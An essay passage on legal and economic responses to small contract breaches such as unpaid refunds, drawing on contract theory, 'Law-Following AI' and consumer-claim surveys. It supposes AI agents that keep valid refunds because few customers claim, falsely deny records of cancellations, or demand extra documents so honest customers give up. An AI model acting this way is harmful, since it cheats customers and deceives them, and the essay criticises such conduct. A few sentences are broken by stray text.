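Parisi and colleagues think the section marks a real difference between two kinds of breach. A party commits a loss-avoiding breach when performing has become a bad bargain, and a gain-seeking breach when a better opportunity has appeared. In their example, a seller agrees to build a machine for 90, expecting to spend 80, and the machine is worth 100 to the buyer. If higher material prices raise the cost to 110, a seller who breaches avoids a loss. If someone else offers 115 for the machine, a seller who breaches seeks a gain. Buyers can also commit either kind, by backing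 out when they no longer need the machine or when they find a cheaper supplier. In all these cases the party in breach can pay expectation damages and still be better off than if it had performed, so the standard theory treats the two kinds alike.

Parisi and colleagues distinguish, on economic grounds, between breaching to avoid a loss and breaching to make a gain. A seller who spends 110 on a machine worth 100 wastes 10 that can't be recovered. But if the seller delivers to the first buyer despite another buyer's offer of 115, the first buyer can resell the machine, and the loss can be small. Discouraging sellers from breaching for gain therefore does fairly little harm. Discouraging a buyer from switching to a cheaper supplier does more, because staying with the expensive one wastes resources that resale can't recover. Their case for disgorgement is therefore stronger against sellers than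 against buyers.

Their other reason bears more directly on AI agents. A seller who is free to breach and pay damages has every reason to look for better offers, whereas nobody looks for a rise in the cost of materials. The buyer can't see how hard the seller is looking, so can't bargain for a sensible discount in return for the risk. An agent that sorts 100,000 customers by how likely they are to give up is also looking for profitable breaches, at almost no cost.

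Ordinary people seem to make the same distinction. Parisi and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues in which a participant could get out of a contract only by paying the other side to agree. Cancelling always produced the same total gain, but participants were less willing to negotiate with someone who wanted to cancel for a profit than with someone who wanted to avoid a loss. When they did agree to let someone cancel for a profit, they got a larger share of the gain.

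Parisi and colleagues call every gain-seeking breach opportunistic, including the sale to a higher bidder, which Dodge would call efficient. A company that refuses a valid refund to save $30 is acting opportunistically even in Dodge's narrower sense. The refusal creates no surplus, so condemning it doesn't require the arguments about resale.

Section 39 nevertheless fits an unpaid refund poorly. The breach has to be deliberate, and the company may say that no person decided to refuse anybody. If its managers knew from the agent's records that most refusals were wrong and left it running, a court could reasonably call the policy deliberate. The answer is less clear if the agent arrived at the policy by trial and error and nobody checked. Section 39 also requires that damages be inadequate, and $30 in damages fully replaces a $30 refund. The customer could reply that a remedy she can't afford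 to pursue protects her inadequately. The word "ordinarily" in the section leaves some room for that argument, but courts would need to be persuaded.

Even if courts did order disgorgement, a single customer would get no more from it than from ordinary damages, because the company's $30 profit from refusing her refund equals her loss. Section 39 also subtracts the damages the company might have to pay from its profit, which leaves zero for a single refund. The $2.78 million is the total across all the refusals, and a court could reach it only by dealing with the customers together, as in a class action.

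### Why courts seldom use either remedy

Most American states allow punitive damages for breach of contract only if the breach is also an independent tort, a civil wrong such as fraud. Edlin and Schwartz explain that the rule against penalty clauses also stops the parties from agreeing in advance on a damages multiplier above one.

Courts have been a little more open to disgorgement. In 2015 the US Supreme Court cited section 39 when it approved a partial award of profits against Nebraska, which had broken an agreement with Kansas, but it stressed the public character of a dispute between states. A federal court applying Arizona law rejected a section 39 claim against the insurer State Farm, partly because the remedy was so new there. In England, the House of Lords approved disgorgement against a man who profited by doing exactly what he had promised not to do. None of these cases involved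 a sum as small as $30.

Multipliers are also difficult to apply in practice. Klass (2007), in *Contracting for Cooperation in Recovery*, observes that after a victim has sued and won, a judge or jury would have to estimate how likely the victim was, at the time of the breach, to do so. He sees no method for making this estimate. The facts vary too much from case to case for statistics to help greatly, and people are prone to bias in such judgments. He allows that multipliers might still work if the courts' errors roughly matched what companies expect.

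AI agents could make this easier. A company that handles refunds through an agent may have a record of every request, refusal and further complaint, and a court could calculate the 4 percent almost directly from it. But a customer suing over $30 would have to obtain the records and pay someone to analyse them, and the records would have to show which of the 100,000 refusals were wrong.

There may be less need for precision when a company simply hasn't paid. *When Is a Willful Breach Willful*, a paper on the economics of deliberate breach, *When Is a Willful Breach Willful*

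 being both its title and its question, describes two grounds on which courts might award more than the loss. On one, a court must find that the breach was inefficient, and be accurate about it, but need not fix the amount exactly. On the other, it can ignore efficiency but has to get the amount right. Failing to pay an undisputed debt is never efficient, so a court could take the first route and award a round sum such as $1,000. It would still have to tell such failures from honest disagreements about whether a refund was due.

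Klass prefers to penalise whatever stops the victim from recovering damages. He starts with a baseball stadium in Richmond, Virginia, whose builder left out grout that the contract required and then certified the work as complete. The Virginia Supreme Court held that the city could sue only for breach of contract, not for fraud. Klass shows that, as a result, the false certificate adds almost nothing to what the builder might have to pay. To prove that the certificate kept it from recovering damages, the city must first prove the bad work, and it can then recover for that work anyway.

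The subscriber who cancels has the same problem. Suppose the company's agent falsely tells her that it has no record of her cancellation. If she can prove that she cancelled, she gets her $15 a month back, and the company owes no more than if it had told the truth. If she can't prove it, she gets nothing. Klass would allow punitive damages for the lie itself. A court would not have to estimate a claim rate, and it could safely set the penalty too high, because deterring lies about a breach doesn't deter efficient breaches.

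California's highest court tried something similar in 1984, when it allowed punitive damages against parties who obstruct recovery after a breach, but it abandoned the rule in 1995. Klass mainly wants courts to enforce such penalties where the parties have agreed on them, but few companies would offer those terms in a $15 subscription. His approach would also miss some of the most effective tactics, because an agent that keeps asking for one more document may never tell the customer anything false.

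## The case that an agent should keep small obligations whether or not anyone will sue

Some lawyers and philosophers would say that a company that owes a customer $30 should pay her, even if it is sure she will never ask for the money. Raising the award to $750 might stop the company from refusing refunds, but the company should have paid them anyway.

### The customer's right to performance

In the simplest version of this argument, a contract gives the customer a right to what the company promised. *A Dual Approach to Contract Remedies* (Knobler, 2012) lists the legal scholar Daniel Friedmann among the writers who treat this right as a kind of property, which the company can't take back without the customer's permission. On this view, a company that wanted to keep refunds it owed to 100,000 customers would have to ask each of them, and hardly any would agree.

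The law sometimes lets people use others' property without permission, as long as they pay for the damage. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock. Staying was sensible, but the shipowner still had to pay. According to Knobler, *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (Friedmann 1989) separates permissible takings like this one from wrongful conduct. Having to pay afterwards doesn't show that someone was entitled to act, since a thief also has to pay for what he took. Saving $30 isn't an emergency, and the company in the refund example doesn't plan to pay most of its customers at all.

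Seana Shiffrin, who teaches philosophy and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, reasons that because American law describes a contract as an enforceable promise, anyone who makes a contract also has a moral duty to keep their word. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), Shiffrin argued that contract law departs from this duty in several ways. Morally, someone who deliberately breaks a promise may deserve blame as well as owing compensation, but contract law generally rules out punitive damages. Under contract law, the victim is also expected to find a replacement. In a later article, which Knobler summarises, Shiffrin describes waiting in vain for a plumber. If the plumber came another day with a check for the wasted time, the customer would still have reason to be annoyed.

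Shiffrin wants the law to leave room for decent people to behave decently, though not to enforce morality as such, and she thinks American contract law sometimes makes decent behavior harder. Consider a clerk whose manager tells him to refuse valid refunds because the company only has to pay people who sue. If he objects, he seems to be arguing with the law as well as with his manager. An AI agent would spare the clerk this choice, but it would also remove someone who might have objected. Moral responsibility would then fall mainly on the managers who choose the agent and its instructions.

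Two replies to Shiffrin appeared in the same law review. Charles Fried's *The Convergence of Contract and Promise* denies that expectation damages depart from the morality of promising. That dispute hardly matters for a refund, where keeping the promise and paying expectation damages both come to $30. Barbara Fried's *What's Morality Got To Do With It?* is more of a challenge, because she doubts that the morality of personal promises has much bearing on deals between strangers. But one can agree that a store doesn't owe its customers what a friend would and still think it should pay its debts.

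### What customers think they have bought

Knobler suggests that both sides are right about different contracts. Businesses typically contract for value, so they don't mind whether they get the goods or the money. Consumers typically contract for performance, and few know that the law would treat breach as an acceptable choice.

The evidence comes mostly from surveys. Shavell asked people about a kitchen renovator who breaks a contract because rising costs would make the job unprofitable. On a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical), the average answer was 2.41. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron asked about a floor refinisher who drops a customer for a better-paid job. The average rating was above 5 on a scale where 7 meant extremely immoral. Across their scenarios, more than three-quarters of an internet panel thought the promisor should perform, and more than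 two-thirds thought a court should order it. In surveys from 2008 and 2009, 81 percent of Americans thought that homeowners who could afford their mortgage payments had a moral duty to make them.

None of these surveys asked about refunds, but people are unlikely to be more tolerant of a company that keeps their money and pays no damages. The other half of Knobler's claim has less support. He assumes, as he admits, that businesses prefer having the choice between performing and paying because it is efficient.

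He also argues that customers lose money when they misunderstand what they are buying. In his example, a buyer agrees to pay $430 for something worth $450 to her, and expects to gain $20. But the seller breaches one contract in five, and when that happens she gains only $2 after legal fees and losses that courts ignore. Her average gain is 0.8 × $20 plus 0.2 × $2, or $16.40. She could have earned $19 by investing the $430, so she is $2.60 worse off for having signed. Someone who pays extra for headphones because of the store's return policy makes the same mistake if the store refuses most returns.

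Knobler would have courts use stronger remedies whenever at least one party is an individual. They would order performance more readily and award damages for distress as well as financial loss. This would cover the customer with the headphones, the subscriber and, if she works under her own name, the freelance designer. But they would still have to sue, so his proposal is more useful for explaining what a company owes them than for getting them paid.

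Knobler discusses law professor Curtis Bridgeman's view that people have a moral duty to pay their mortgages but limited companies don't, because anyone who deals with such a company knows the risk. Knobler finds this circular, since it would make any rule fair as long as everyone knew about it. Even if knowing were enough, people who buy headphones probably don't know that the store might ignore a valid return.

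### Neither performing nor paying

Someone could reject all of this and still think that the company should pay, even if a contract is a choice between performing and paying damages, as Posner and others read Holmes. Knobler quotes a version in which a promise to deliver a cabinet means a promise to deliver it "or else pay expectation damages, at Seller’s option". A company that silently keeps a $30 refund has done neither, and the contract doesn't give it a third option of keeping the money and hoping that no one claims it.

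A follower of Holmes could say that a contractual duty is only a prediction about what courts will do. On that view, if 4 percent of customers claim, the company can predict that it will usually pay nothing. Webb (2020), in *Duties and Damages*, notes that if someone contracts to sell his shoes and then keeps them, a court will probably order him to pay damages rather than hand over the shoes. If the lack of compulsion made delivery optional, it would seem to make damages optional too, since nothing compels the seller to pay them until the buyer sues.

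Some legal scholars accept something close to this. In *Why There is No Duty to Pay Damages* (2011), Oman argues that the victim of a breach has a power to extract money through the courts, but that the other side has no duty to compensate her. If so, a company that waits for a lawsuit breaches no further duty by waiting. Stephen Smith defends a similar view. According to Gardner's *Damages Without Duty*, Smith observes that a wrongdoer who pays before a lawsuit can still lose it, unless the victim accepted the payment as a settlement. Smith also thinks it would be odd to have a duty to pay a sum that nobody can know until a court fixes it.

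Gardner replies that people settle before trial every day, and that a duty can depend on someone else's cooperation. If he promises to meet a friend for lunch, he can keep the promise only if the friend turns up, but he has still made it. In Britain and British Columbia, interest on damages can run from the date of the wrong, which Gardner says makes most sense if the money was already due. He also thinks people can have a duty to pay without knowing the amount, because they often have duties whose exact content they can't work out in advance.

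The contract itself requires the company to pay a $30 refund, so the refund doesn't depend on who is right about damages. Smith (2011), in *Why Courts Make Orders (And What This Tells us About Damages)*, accepts that some court orders only tell people to do what they already had a duty to do, and here the receipt already shows the amount. Oman sides with the English jurist Frederick Pollock, who told Holmes that paying damages is no part of the duty to keep a contract. The company paid neither the refund nor damages, so it failed to comply both on Pollock's view, which required the refund, and on Holmes's, which allowed either.

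Smith and Oman's case is stronger for losses that follow from the refusal. Suppose the customer's bank charges her a $25 fee because the refund never arrived. The company's agent can't know about the fee unless she mentions it, so it could reasonably wait to hear from her before paying anything beyond the $30.

### What law-following AI would require

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit their principals. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when that pays. They compare a henchman to Holmes's bad man. An agent that refuses refunds because few customers claim them would be acting as a henchman, even if nobody had told it to refuse them.

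*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require the people who develop or use them to ensure they comply. This would add to the principal's ordinary liability, which may not be enough on its own, according to the paper, for several reasons, including the difficulty of detecting what an agent has done. That difficulty also applies to small refusals.

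It is unclear whether the proposal covers a $30 refund. O’Keefe and colleagues mention breaches of contract among the violations that someone can commit with a computer. But they are unsure which laws agents should have to follow, and they put criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law ahead of more specialised fields. They think the case is strongest for government work and leave open what the law should require of private companies. They would let agents take some legal risk. A developer could therefore build an agent that follows all the laws O’Keefe and colleagues consider most important and still ignores refunds that are due.

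Two of their arguments reach further. One concerns laws against deceptive business practices. They suggest that an agent would comply with these laws if it never made false or misleading statements to get somebody's property, whatever one thinks about its mental states. Such an agent could not tell the subscriber that it had no record of her cancellation when it had one.

The other concerns an agent that is unsure what the law requires and tries to predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the agent should ignore its ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence, because those things might change the outcome without making the conduct legal. They don't discuss customers who give up, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since the chance that a customer never reaches a court has no bearing on whether the company owes her $30.

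### Four ways to build the duty into an agent

Even someone who accepts the duty has to decide what the agent should do when it can't tell whether a refund is due. Suppose a customer returns her headphones and the warehouse records an empty box. She says she packed them. She may be lying, or a courier or warehouse worker may have stolen them, in which case the company bears the loss under its own terms. The agent estimates a 70 percent chance that she is telling the truth.

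The most obvious instruction is never to breach a contract. Researchers have measured how much such instructions change what agents do, and in clear cases it is at least obvious how to comply. In the empty-box case, the agent can be certain of not breaching only if it pays, and fraudsters would soon learn to send empty boxes. If the ban covers only breaches the agent is certain about, the agent can refuse any claim that is open to doubt. A compromise would be to pay whenever the customer is more likely than not to be honest, which would get this customer her $30. But if another 1,000 customers with $30 claims each had a 40 percent chance of being honest, the agent would refuse them all. Each refusal would seem reasonable, but about 400 honest people would lose a total of $12,000.

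An agent could also look for debts and pay them without waiting for a claim. It would return the subscriber's $15 when it noticed the cancellation, pay the designer's missing $50, and refund the headphones as soon as the warehouse scanned them. In the earlier example, this would pay the 96,000 customers whom a damages multiplier can help only by deterring breaches. It wouldn't help with the empty box, because the agent has to know about a debt before it can pay it.

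Sending the customer $21, which is 70 percent of $30, would be right on average but wrong for every customer, since each is owed either $30 or nothing. It could also work against honest customers, because few people would fight over the remaining $9. Gardner explains that one good reason for the law not to count such payments, unless the victim agrees, is that they make the full amount less worth pursuing.

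A more demanding approach is to judge the agent's policy over all its cases. One test is whether the company would still choose the policy if every customer it wrongly turned away later claimed. Suppose that 1,000 customers report an empty box, and 700 of them are honest. The agent first asks for the courier's receipt, which shows the parcel's weight. It then considers asking the customers who sent a receipt to post a signed statement as well. As before, a customer who claims costs the company $50, including $20 for handling. These figures are invented and leave out the small cost of sending the requests.

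| | Courier's receipt | Statement by post |
|---|---|---|
| False claims stopped | 240 | 10 |
| Honest customers who give up | 50 | 200 |
| Company's gain if 4% of those honest customers claim | $8,600 | $5,900 |
| Company's gain if all of them claim | $6,200 | −$3,700 |

Both requests are profitable at the actual claim rate. If everybody claimed, the receipt would still be worth asking for because it stops a lot of fraud, but the statement would not, since nearly all its profit comes from honest people who give up. An agent that looked at one customer at a time could easily miss this difference, because asking for one more document seems harmless and the terms may allow it. *Law-Following AI* touches on this problem when it warns in its research agenda that law-abiding agents will have strong incentives to find and exploit gaps in the law.

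These numbers are hard to get because honest customers and fraudsters who give up both just stop writing, so the agent can't count each group from its own records. The company could have a person investigate a random sample of abandoned claims, though some would remain unresolved. Even the better policy is also open to a moral objection, because 50 honest customers lose their money while about 60 fraudsters are paid. If each customer has her own right to a refund, as Friedmann would say, the company can't make up for refusing her by overpaying someone else.

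Finally, software could take the decision away from the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system in which the two sides write their contract in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which carries out a payment or booking only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold whatever the agent tries to do, provided the Airlock works properly and the contract's models of the outside world are accurate.

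In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. It releases the fee when the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, and returns it to the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. The agent can't commit more than €2,000 or book a hotel rated below 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so both sides agree in advance on an "expert", an AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its ratings as final.

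This would suit some small obligations well. The company could place the designer's $250 with the Airlock before she starts work, and a subscription contract could rule out any charge after a cancellation. A refund contract might release $30 when the warehouse records the headphones as returned. In the empty-box case there is no such record, so the agent has no proof to offer and the customer gets nothing, even if she is honest.

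The contract could let an expert decide from her messages and photos instead. But Ciliberto and colleagues warn that the way people present evidence can influence an expert, and a practised fraudster may present it better than an honest customer. They also acknowledge that records sometimes can't show whether something went wrong, in which case the parties need other evidence or have to accept the risk.

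Customers who don't act will still lose their refunds if the company drafts the contract so that unclaimed money goes back to it after 30 days, and the software will enforce that term perfectly. Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that a party may propose terms that favour it in ways the other side doesn't notice. The company would also have to set aside $3 million to cover 100,000 possible refunds, and it has little reason to do that unless customers or regulators ask.

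### Doubtful claims, loyalty and competition

The empty box suggests a general objection, that an agent working for one side should not judge disputed claims. The law is rarely the hard part of a refund dispute. *Law-Following AI* cites a test in which GPT-4, now a very old model, applied legal rules correctly 82.2 percent of the time. But legal skill would not tell an agent what was in the box. A person could investigate, but if each claim takes $20 of staff time, reviewing 1,000 claims costs $20,000 to settle disputes worth $30,000.

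This objection is a good reason for the agent to ask for evidence and to pass difficult cases to a person, but not to refuse, because refusing also means judging the claim. It doesn't apply when the company's own records show that the money is due, as they would for the subscriber whose cancellation is on file.

Another objection is that an agent should be loyal to its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that ordinary agency law only requires agents to obey lawful instructions. That answer works better for fraud than for an unpaid refund. A clerk who defrauds a customer is personally liable, but one who refuses a refund usually isn't, because the contract is between the customer and the company. A company could therefore argue that whether to keep its contracts is its own decision.

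With small refunds, the company has usually not decided to refuse valid claims. It has told the agent to keep costs down, and an agent that pays what the company owes is not disobeying that instruction. If the company does want valid claims refused, someone has to put that in writing, which many managers would be reluctant to do. A loyal agent could at least report that a policy is saving money mainly because honest customers give up, so that managers have to decide whether to keep it.

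Competition is probably the hardest problem. In the earlier example, the company gained $2.78 million by refusing 100,000 refunds. If it sells a million pairs of headphones, it can undercut an honest rival by $2.78 a pair. *Law-Following AI* describes every legal constraint on an agent as "a tax on the principal’s goals" and predicts demand for agents without such constraints. An honest company could advertise that software guarantees its refunds, which would give customers something to compare. But if Knobler is right, most customers already assume companies keep their promises, and few would pay extra for a guarantee.

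The disadvantage would be smaller if rivals' agents had the same limits. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable laws, and that Anthropic trained its models to prefer responses less associated with illegal or fraudulent activity. If competing companies buy agents from the same few developers, it might be that none of those agents will cheat customers. That would help only if the developers' rules covered unpaid refunds as well as crimes, and a company that disliked the rules could still look for another supplier.

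## How many victims of small breaches are compensated

The refund example used a made-up figure of 4 percent for the share of refused customers who went on to claim. Researchers have measured similar-sounding rates that range from about 1 percent to more than 80 percent, mainly because each covers a different group of people. Most customers who ask a seller for a refund get one, but many others never ask for money that a company owes them, and hardly anyone sues after a refusal.

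### The stages of a dispute

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps that lead to a dispute, called naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realise that something has harmed them. They blame when they hold someone else responsible and think something could be done about it, and they claim when they ask that person or company for a remedy. A dispute begins only if the other side rejects the claim. A partial offer counts as a rejection, as does a delay that the victim takes for resistance.

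The subscriber whose cancellation the company ignored can give up at any point in trying to get her $15 back. She first has to spot the charge on her bank statement. She then has to remember that she cancelled, so that she blames the company and not herself. If she writes in and the company refuses, she has to write again. After that, she would need a court or an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds both sides.

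Felstiner and colleagues thought that most people drop out early, and suspected that noticing an injury might matter more than any later step. They worried that small claims courts and legal services would mostly help people who had already got past the early steps. Their paper proposed research and offered few figures of its own, but researchers have since measured most of the steps after the first.

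### Customers who complain

The latest UK government survey of consumer problems, *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), covers the year to spring 2024. It questioned 6,336 adults and collected details of about 9,900 incidents. It counted any problem with a purchase that caused stress, cost money or took up time, so its figures include late trains and shoddy goods as well as clear breaches of contract. The median loss, including the value of the customer's time, was £32, about the same as the headphones refund.

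Customers acted on 78 percent of these incidents. When they did, they contacted the seller directly in 75 percent of cases, left an online review in 14 percent, used a dispute-resolution service in 5 percent and took legal action in 1 percent.

When customers asked for a full or partial refund, sellers gave one in 83 percent of cases. In another 2 percent the seller had promised a refund but not yet paid it, and in 15 percent the customer got no refund. This is probably the best evidence for defenders of the present system, who argue that companies mostly pay small debts without a lawsuit. Customers got what they asked for, or something they hadn't asked for, in 58 percent of problems with products costing up to £100, but in only 23 percent with products costing over £5,000. This is what we would expect if Friedman is right that reputation works best for small, simple sums.

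The 83 percent, however, counts a partial refund as a success and covers only people who asked, and people are more likely to ask when they expect to succeed. In 21 percent of the incidents in which customers did nothing, they said it was because they expected to fail. The products in those cases had a median value of £189, so not all of them were cheap. On the other hand, some of the customers who asked and got nothing may not have had a right to a refund.

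Addario and colleagues also compared what customers asked for with what they received, excluding incidents where only an apology or explanation was at stake. Out of every 100 incidents, customers asked for something in 56. They got all of it in 36, got less or something different in 10, and got nothing in 10. They didn't ask in the other 44, but sellers gave them something anyway in 16 of those. In total, customers got nothing in 38 incidents, and in 28 of those they hadn't asked.

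Only 39 percent of complaints that a seller had not honoured a warranty or guarantee ended well for the customer, compared with 53 percent of other incidents. Someone who reports a dishonoured warranty has often been refused once already, so the 39 percent figure may be a better guide than the 83 percent figure to what happens after a company's first refusal.

### Money that people never ask for

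Train delays show more clearly how many people ask for compensation. British train companies owe it to passengers when a train is late enough. The sum is usually small, and the company knows the train was late.

More than half of rail passengers entitled to compensation for a delay don't claim it. The passenger watchdog Transport Focus' *Rail delays and compensation* (2016), which drew on interviews with over 7,000 passengers, found that the share of eligible passengers who claimed rose from 12 percent in 2013 to 35 percent in 2016. Transport Focus' *Delay repay compensation* reports that the share reached 47 percent in 2023 and then fell to 45 percent in the latest survey.

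Ignorance explains much of this. In the 2016 survey, 57 percent of eligible passengers either didn't know they could claim or didn't think about it. The size of the payment probably matters too. Transport Focus' *Welcome improvements but more to be done to improve rail delay compensation* (2020) reports that 37 percent of all eligible passengers claimed, compared with 46 percent of those whose scheme paid only for delays of at least 30 minutes. Most of the others could claim for shorter delays, which bring smaller payments.

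Passengers who claim are usually paid. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates the railways, reports an approval rate of 81.6 percent for 2024–25 in *Complaints handling and delay compensation*. Some of the rejected claims will have come from people who weren't eligible. If eligible claimants did at least as well as the average claimant, between 37 and 45 percent of all eligible passengers were compensated. Most of the others never claimed, so the train companies kept that money without having to reject a claim.

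The claim rate rose from 12 percent in 2013 to 45 percent in 2025. A court that based a damages multiplier on the 2013 rate would have used about 8, while the 2025 rate gives little more than 2.

### Who stays silent

In the UK consumer survey, 36 percent of people who had a problem took no action on at least one. The share was 47 percent among those aged 18 to 29 and between 30 and 36 percent in the older groups. It was 54 percent among unemployed people and 36 percent among those in paid work. People with a health condition that greatly affected their daily life were also more likely to take no action on a problem, at 42 percent.

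Household income made no significant difference to whether people acted, but feeling short of money did. Of those who found it quite difficult to get by, 44 percent had let a problem go, compared with 33 percent of those living comfortably. Among people who had let a problem go, 20 percent of those who found it very difficult to get by said they had not known whom to contact or how to complain, compared with 7 percent of those living comfortably.

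Addario and colleagues found no significant difference between native English speakers and others in whether they acted on a problem. But among people who had let a problem go, 14 percent of native English speakers said that at least one had been resolved without any action on their part, compared with 7 percent of the others. People from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely as white people to say they hadn't known how to complain.

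These comparisons probably overstate how much the groups differ in willingness to complain. Someone with ten problems has more chances to let one go than someone with a single problem, and young people and people short of money were more likely to have had problems. Still, a company that learned to identify customers who seldom complain would probably select many who were young, unemployed or ill, even if it never looked at their age, employment or health.

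### What the law forces companies to pay

In the United States, the best count of small formal claims comes from *Arbitration Study* (2015), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The study used the records of the American Arbitration Association, which handles the vast majority of consumer finance arbitrations, and covered credit cards, bank accounts, payday loans, prepaid cards, student loans and car loans. Tens of millions of people had financial contracts that could send their disputes to arbitration, but from 2010 to 2012 about 25 cases a year involved a consumer's claim for $1,000 or less. Of the 52 such cases filed in the first two years, arbitrators decided 19 and awarded the consumer something in four.

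Most of the contracts also let customers use a small claims court. In 2012, consumers in places with a combined population of about 85 million filed fewer than 870 small claims against the companies that had issued about 80 percent of credit card debt. That is fewer than one for every 97,000 residents. The same companies filed more than 41,000 cases against individuals, probably nearly all to collect debts. Small claims court is evidently cheap enough for a company that files thousands of similar cases.

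These numbers could be low because banks refund a wrong fee whenever a customer calls, so nobody needs an arbitrator. In a telephone survey in late 2014, the CFPB asked 1,007 credit card holders what they would do if their card company had been charging them for a service they were sure they had not signed up for, and customer service refused to do anything about it. Only 1.4 percent said they would seek legal advice or sue with a lawyer, and another 0.7 percent mentioned legal proceedings without a lawyer. 1.7 percent said they would accept the fee or do nothing.

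Most respondents (57.2 percent) said they would cancel the card. That supports the argument from reputation, although cancelling doesn't get the fee back, and some of them might not follow through. Another 9.9 percent said they would go to a government agency. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the survey can't distinguish 2 percent from 4 percent, but it does show that few cardholders were ready to sue.

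The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objects that the CFPB underrates arbitration. It points out that more and more companies offer to pay up to $10,000 to a customer who wins, whatever the size of the disputed charge. Such an offer could make even a $30 claim worth bringing for a customer who knew about it, but few seem to know. Among cardholders whose contracts contained an arbitration clause, 54.4 percent didn't know whether they could sue in court and 38.6 percent thought they could, most of them wrongly.

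In the British figures, customers asked for something and got less than they wanted, or nothing, in about 20 percent of incidents. They took legal action in about 0.8 percent of all incidents (1 percent of the 78 percent in which they acted) and used a dispute-resolution service in about 4 percent. Even if all these customers had first been refused some or all of what they asked for, only about one refused customer in 25 would have taken legal action, and about one in five would have used a dispute-resolution service.

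With the costs in the refund example, refusing a refund is profitable as long as fewer than about 60 percent of the refused customers claim. If one in five did, the company would still gain $19.80 per refusal. The estimate leaves out customers who keep complaining until the company pays. They could easily outnumber those who go to a dispute service, but there would have to be very many of them to bring the rate up to 60 percent.

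### When the lawsuit is already over

In a class settlement, someone else has already sued and the company has agreed to pay. Most customers still don't claim the money, even though they often only have to send in a form.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, obtained data on 149 class action settlements from seven firms that administer them. Most were the largest settlements those firms had handled between 2013 and 2015. According to the FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), in the median settlement 9 percent of the people notified sent in a claim. The average, weighted by the number of people in each settlement, was 4 percent. The CFPB had earlier found a median of 8 percent in 105 settlements over financial products, and a weighted average of 4 percent, or 11 percent without one case that had 190 million members.

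How people hear about the money seems to matter a good deal. The table combines the FTC's figures for class settlements with its figures for refunds the agency itself pays after winning a case.

| How the money is offered | Share who claim it or cash the check |
|---|---|
| Class settlement, notice by email | about 3% |
| Class settlement, notice by postcard | about 6% |
| Class settlement, mailed packet with a claim form | about 10% |
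| FTC refund, people must apply | 5–20% |
| FTC refund, check mailed without an application | 67% |

Postcards with a detachable claim form did about as well as the packets. Administrators choose the method to suit the case, and the FTC asks people to apply mainly when it has no good list of customers, so these comparisons are not experiments. But the gap between the last two rows is so wide that having to apply must account for much of it.

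The FTC found no significant relationship between the size of the typical payment and the share of people who claimed it. If people had been weighing the money against the trouble of claiming it, larger payments should have brought in more claims. Many may not have understood that they could claim a payment. When the FTC showed people sample emails about a settlement, fewer than half understood that the message concerned a settlement or a refund, and about 40 percent understood what they had to do to get paid. Some suspected the emails were not genuine. Settlements whose notices described the payment prominently and in plain English had higher claim rates.

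The rate in the refund example is also 4 percent, but only by coincidence. A customer who ignores an unexpected email about a lawsuit may be willing to argue with a shop that has just refused her a refund, so a court that based a damages multiplier on class settlement figures would probably set it too high.

### Suppliers who want to keep the customer

Small businesses and freelancers are often the ones owed a small debt. The UK government's *Late payment consultation* (2026) estimates that customers owe British businesses £26 billion in late payments at any given time. Late payment affects more than 1.5 million businesses, or 28 percent, each year. These businesses are owed about £17,000 on average and spend an average of 86 hours a year chasing the money. If that time is worth £20 an hour, the chasing costs each of them an average of £1,720 a year.

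An average of £17,000 is much more than is at stake in a small breach, and most late bills are presumably paid in the end. The figures are therefore weak evidence about cases like that of a designer whose client pays only $200 of a $250 invoice. But they show that late payment is common even when the sums are large enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

Unlike a badly treated shopper, who can threaten to take her business elsewhere, the designer may also stay silent because arguing over $50 could mean losing next month's work from the client. *Tackling late payments*, a submission from the British small-business network Enterprise Nation, says that the network's members often avoid complaining because they fear damaging the relationship or expect a weak result, but it doesn't say how many. Still, in the research behind the government's figures, 15 percent of businesses said they had avoided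 particular customers because of how they paid.

Interest on late bills is an even clearer example of a small debt that few people would pursue. British law provides for interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, although large companies can often avoid it by contract. If the base rate is 4 percent, a client who pays a £250 bill 30 days late owes about £2.50 in interest. The UK government said in March 2026 that it intended to make large companies report the interest they owe and the interest they have paid. The difference would directly measure the enforcement gap for this kind of debt.

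### Breaches that nobody noticed

Every survey described here counts only problems that people know about, so it misses a subscriber who never notices the $15 charge. The CFPB has acknowledged the same problem in consumer finance. It believes some people don't know they have been harmed because the harm isn't obvious to a layperson.

This could make the real claim rate much lower than the surveys suggest. Suppose a company wrongly keeps charging 1,000 people who have cancelled, and 400 of them notice. If 300 of those ask for a refund and the company grants 83 percent of the requests, as in the British survey, it repays 249 people. A survey would show that 62 percent of victims were repaid, when the true figure is 25 percent. Nobody knows whether 400 in 1,000 is realistic.

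Even for trains, where every delay is on record, no data exist on how many claims passengers could have made but didn't, according to *Railways* (Mather, 2025), a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament. The 45 percent figure comes from asking passengers about their journeys.

Asking people about a loss can also make them notice it, which spoils the measurement. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that researchers could avoid this in some cases. For example, they could find house buyers with unfair loans by inspecting the loan documents instead of asking the buyers.

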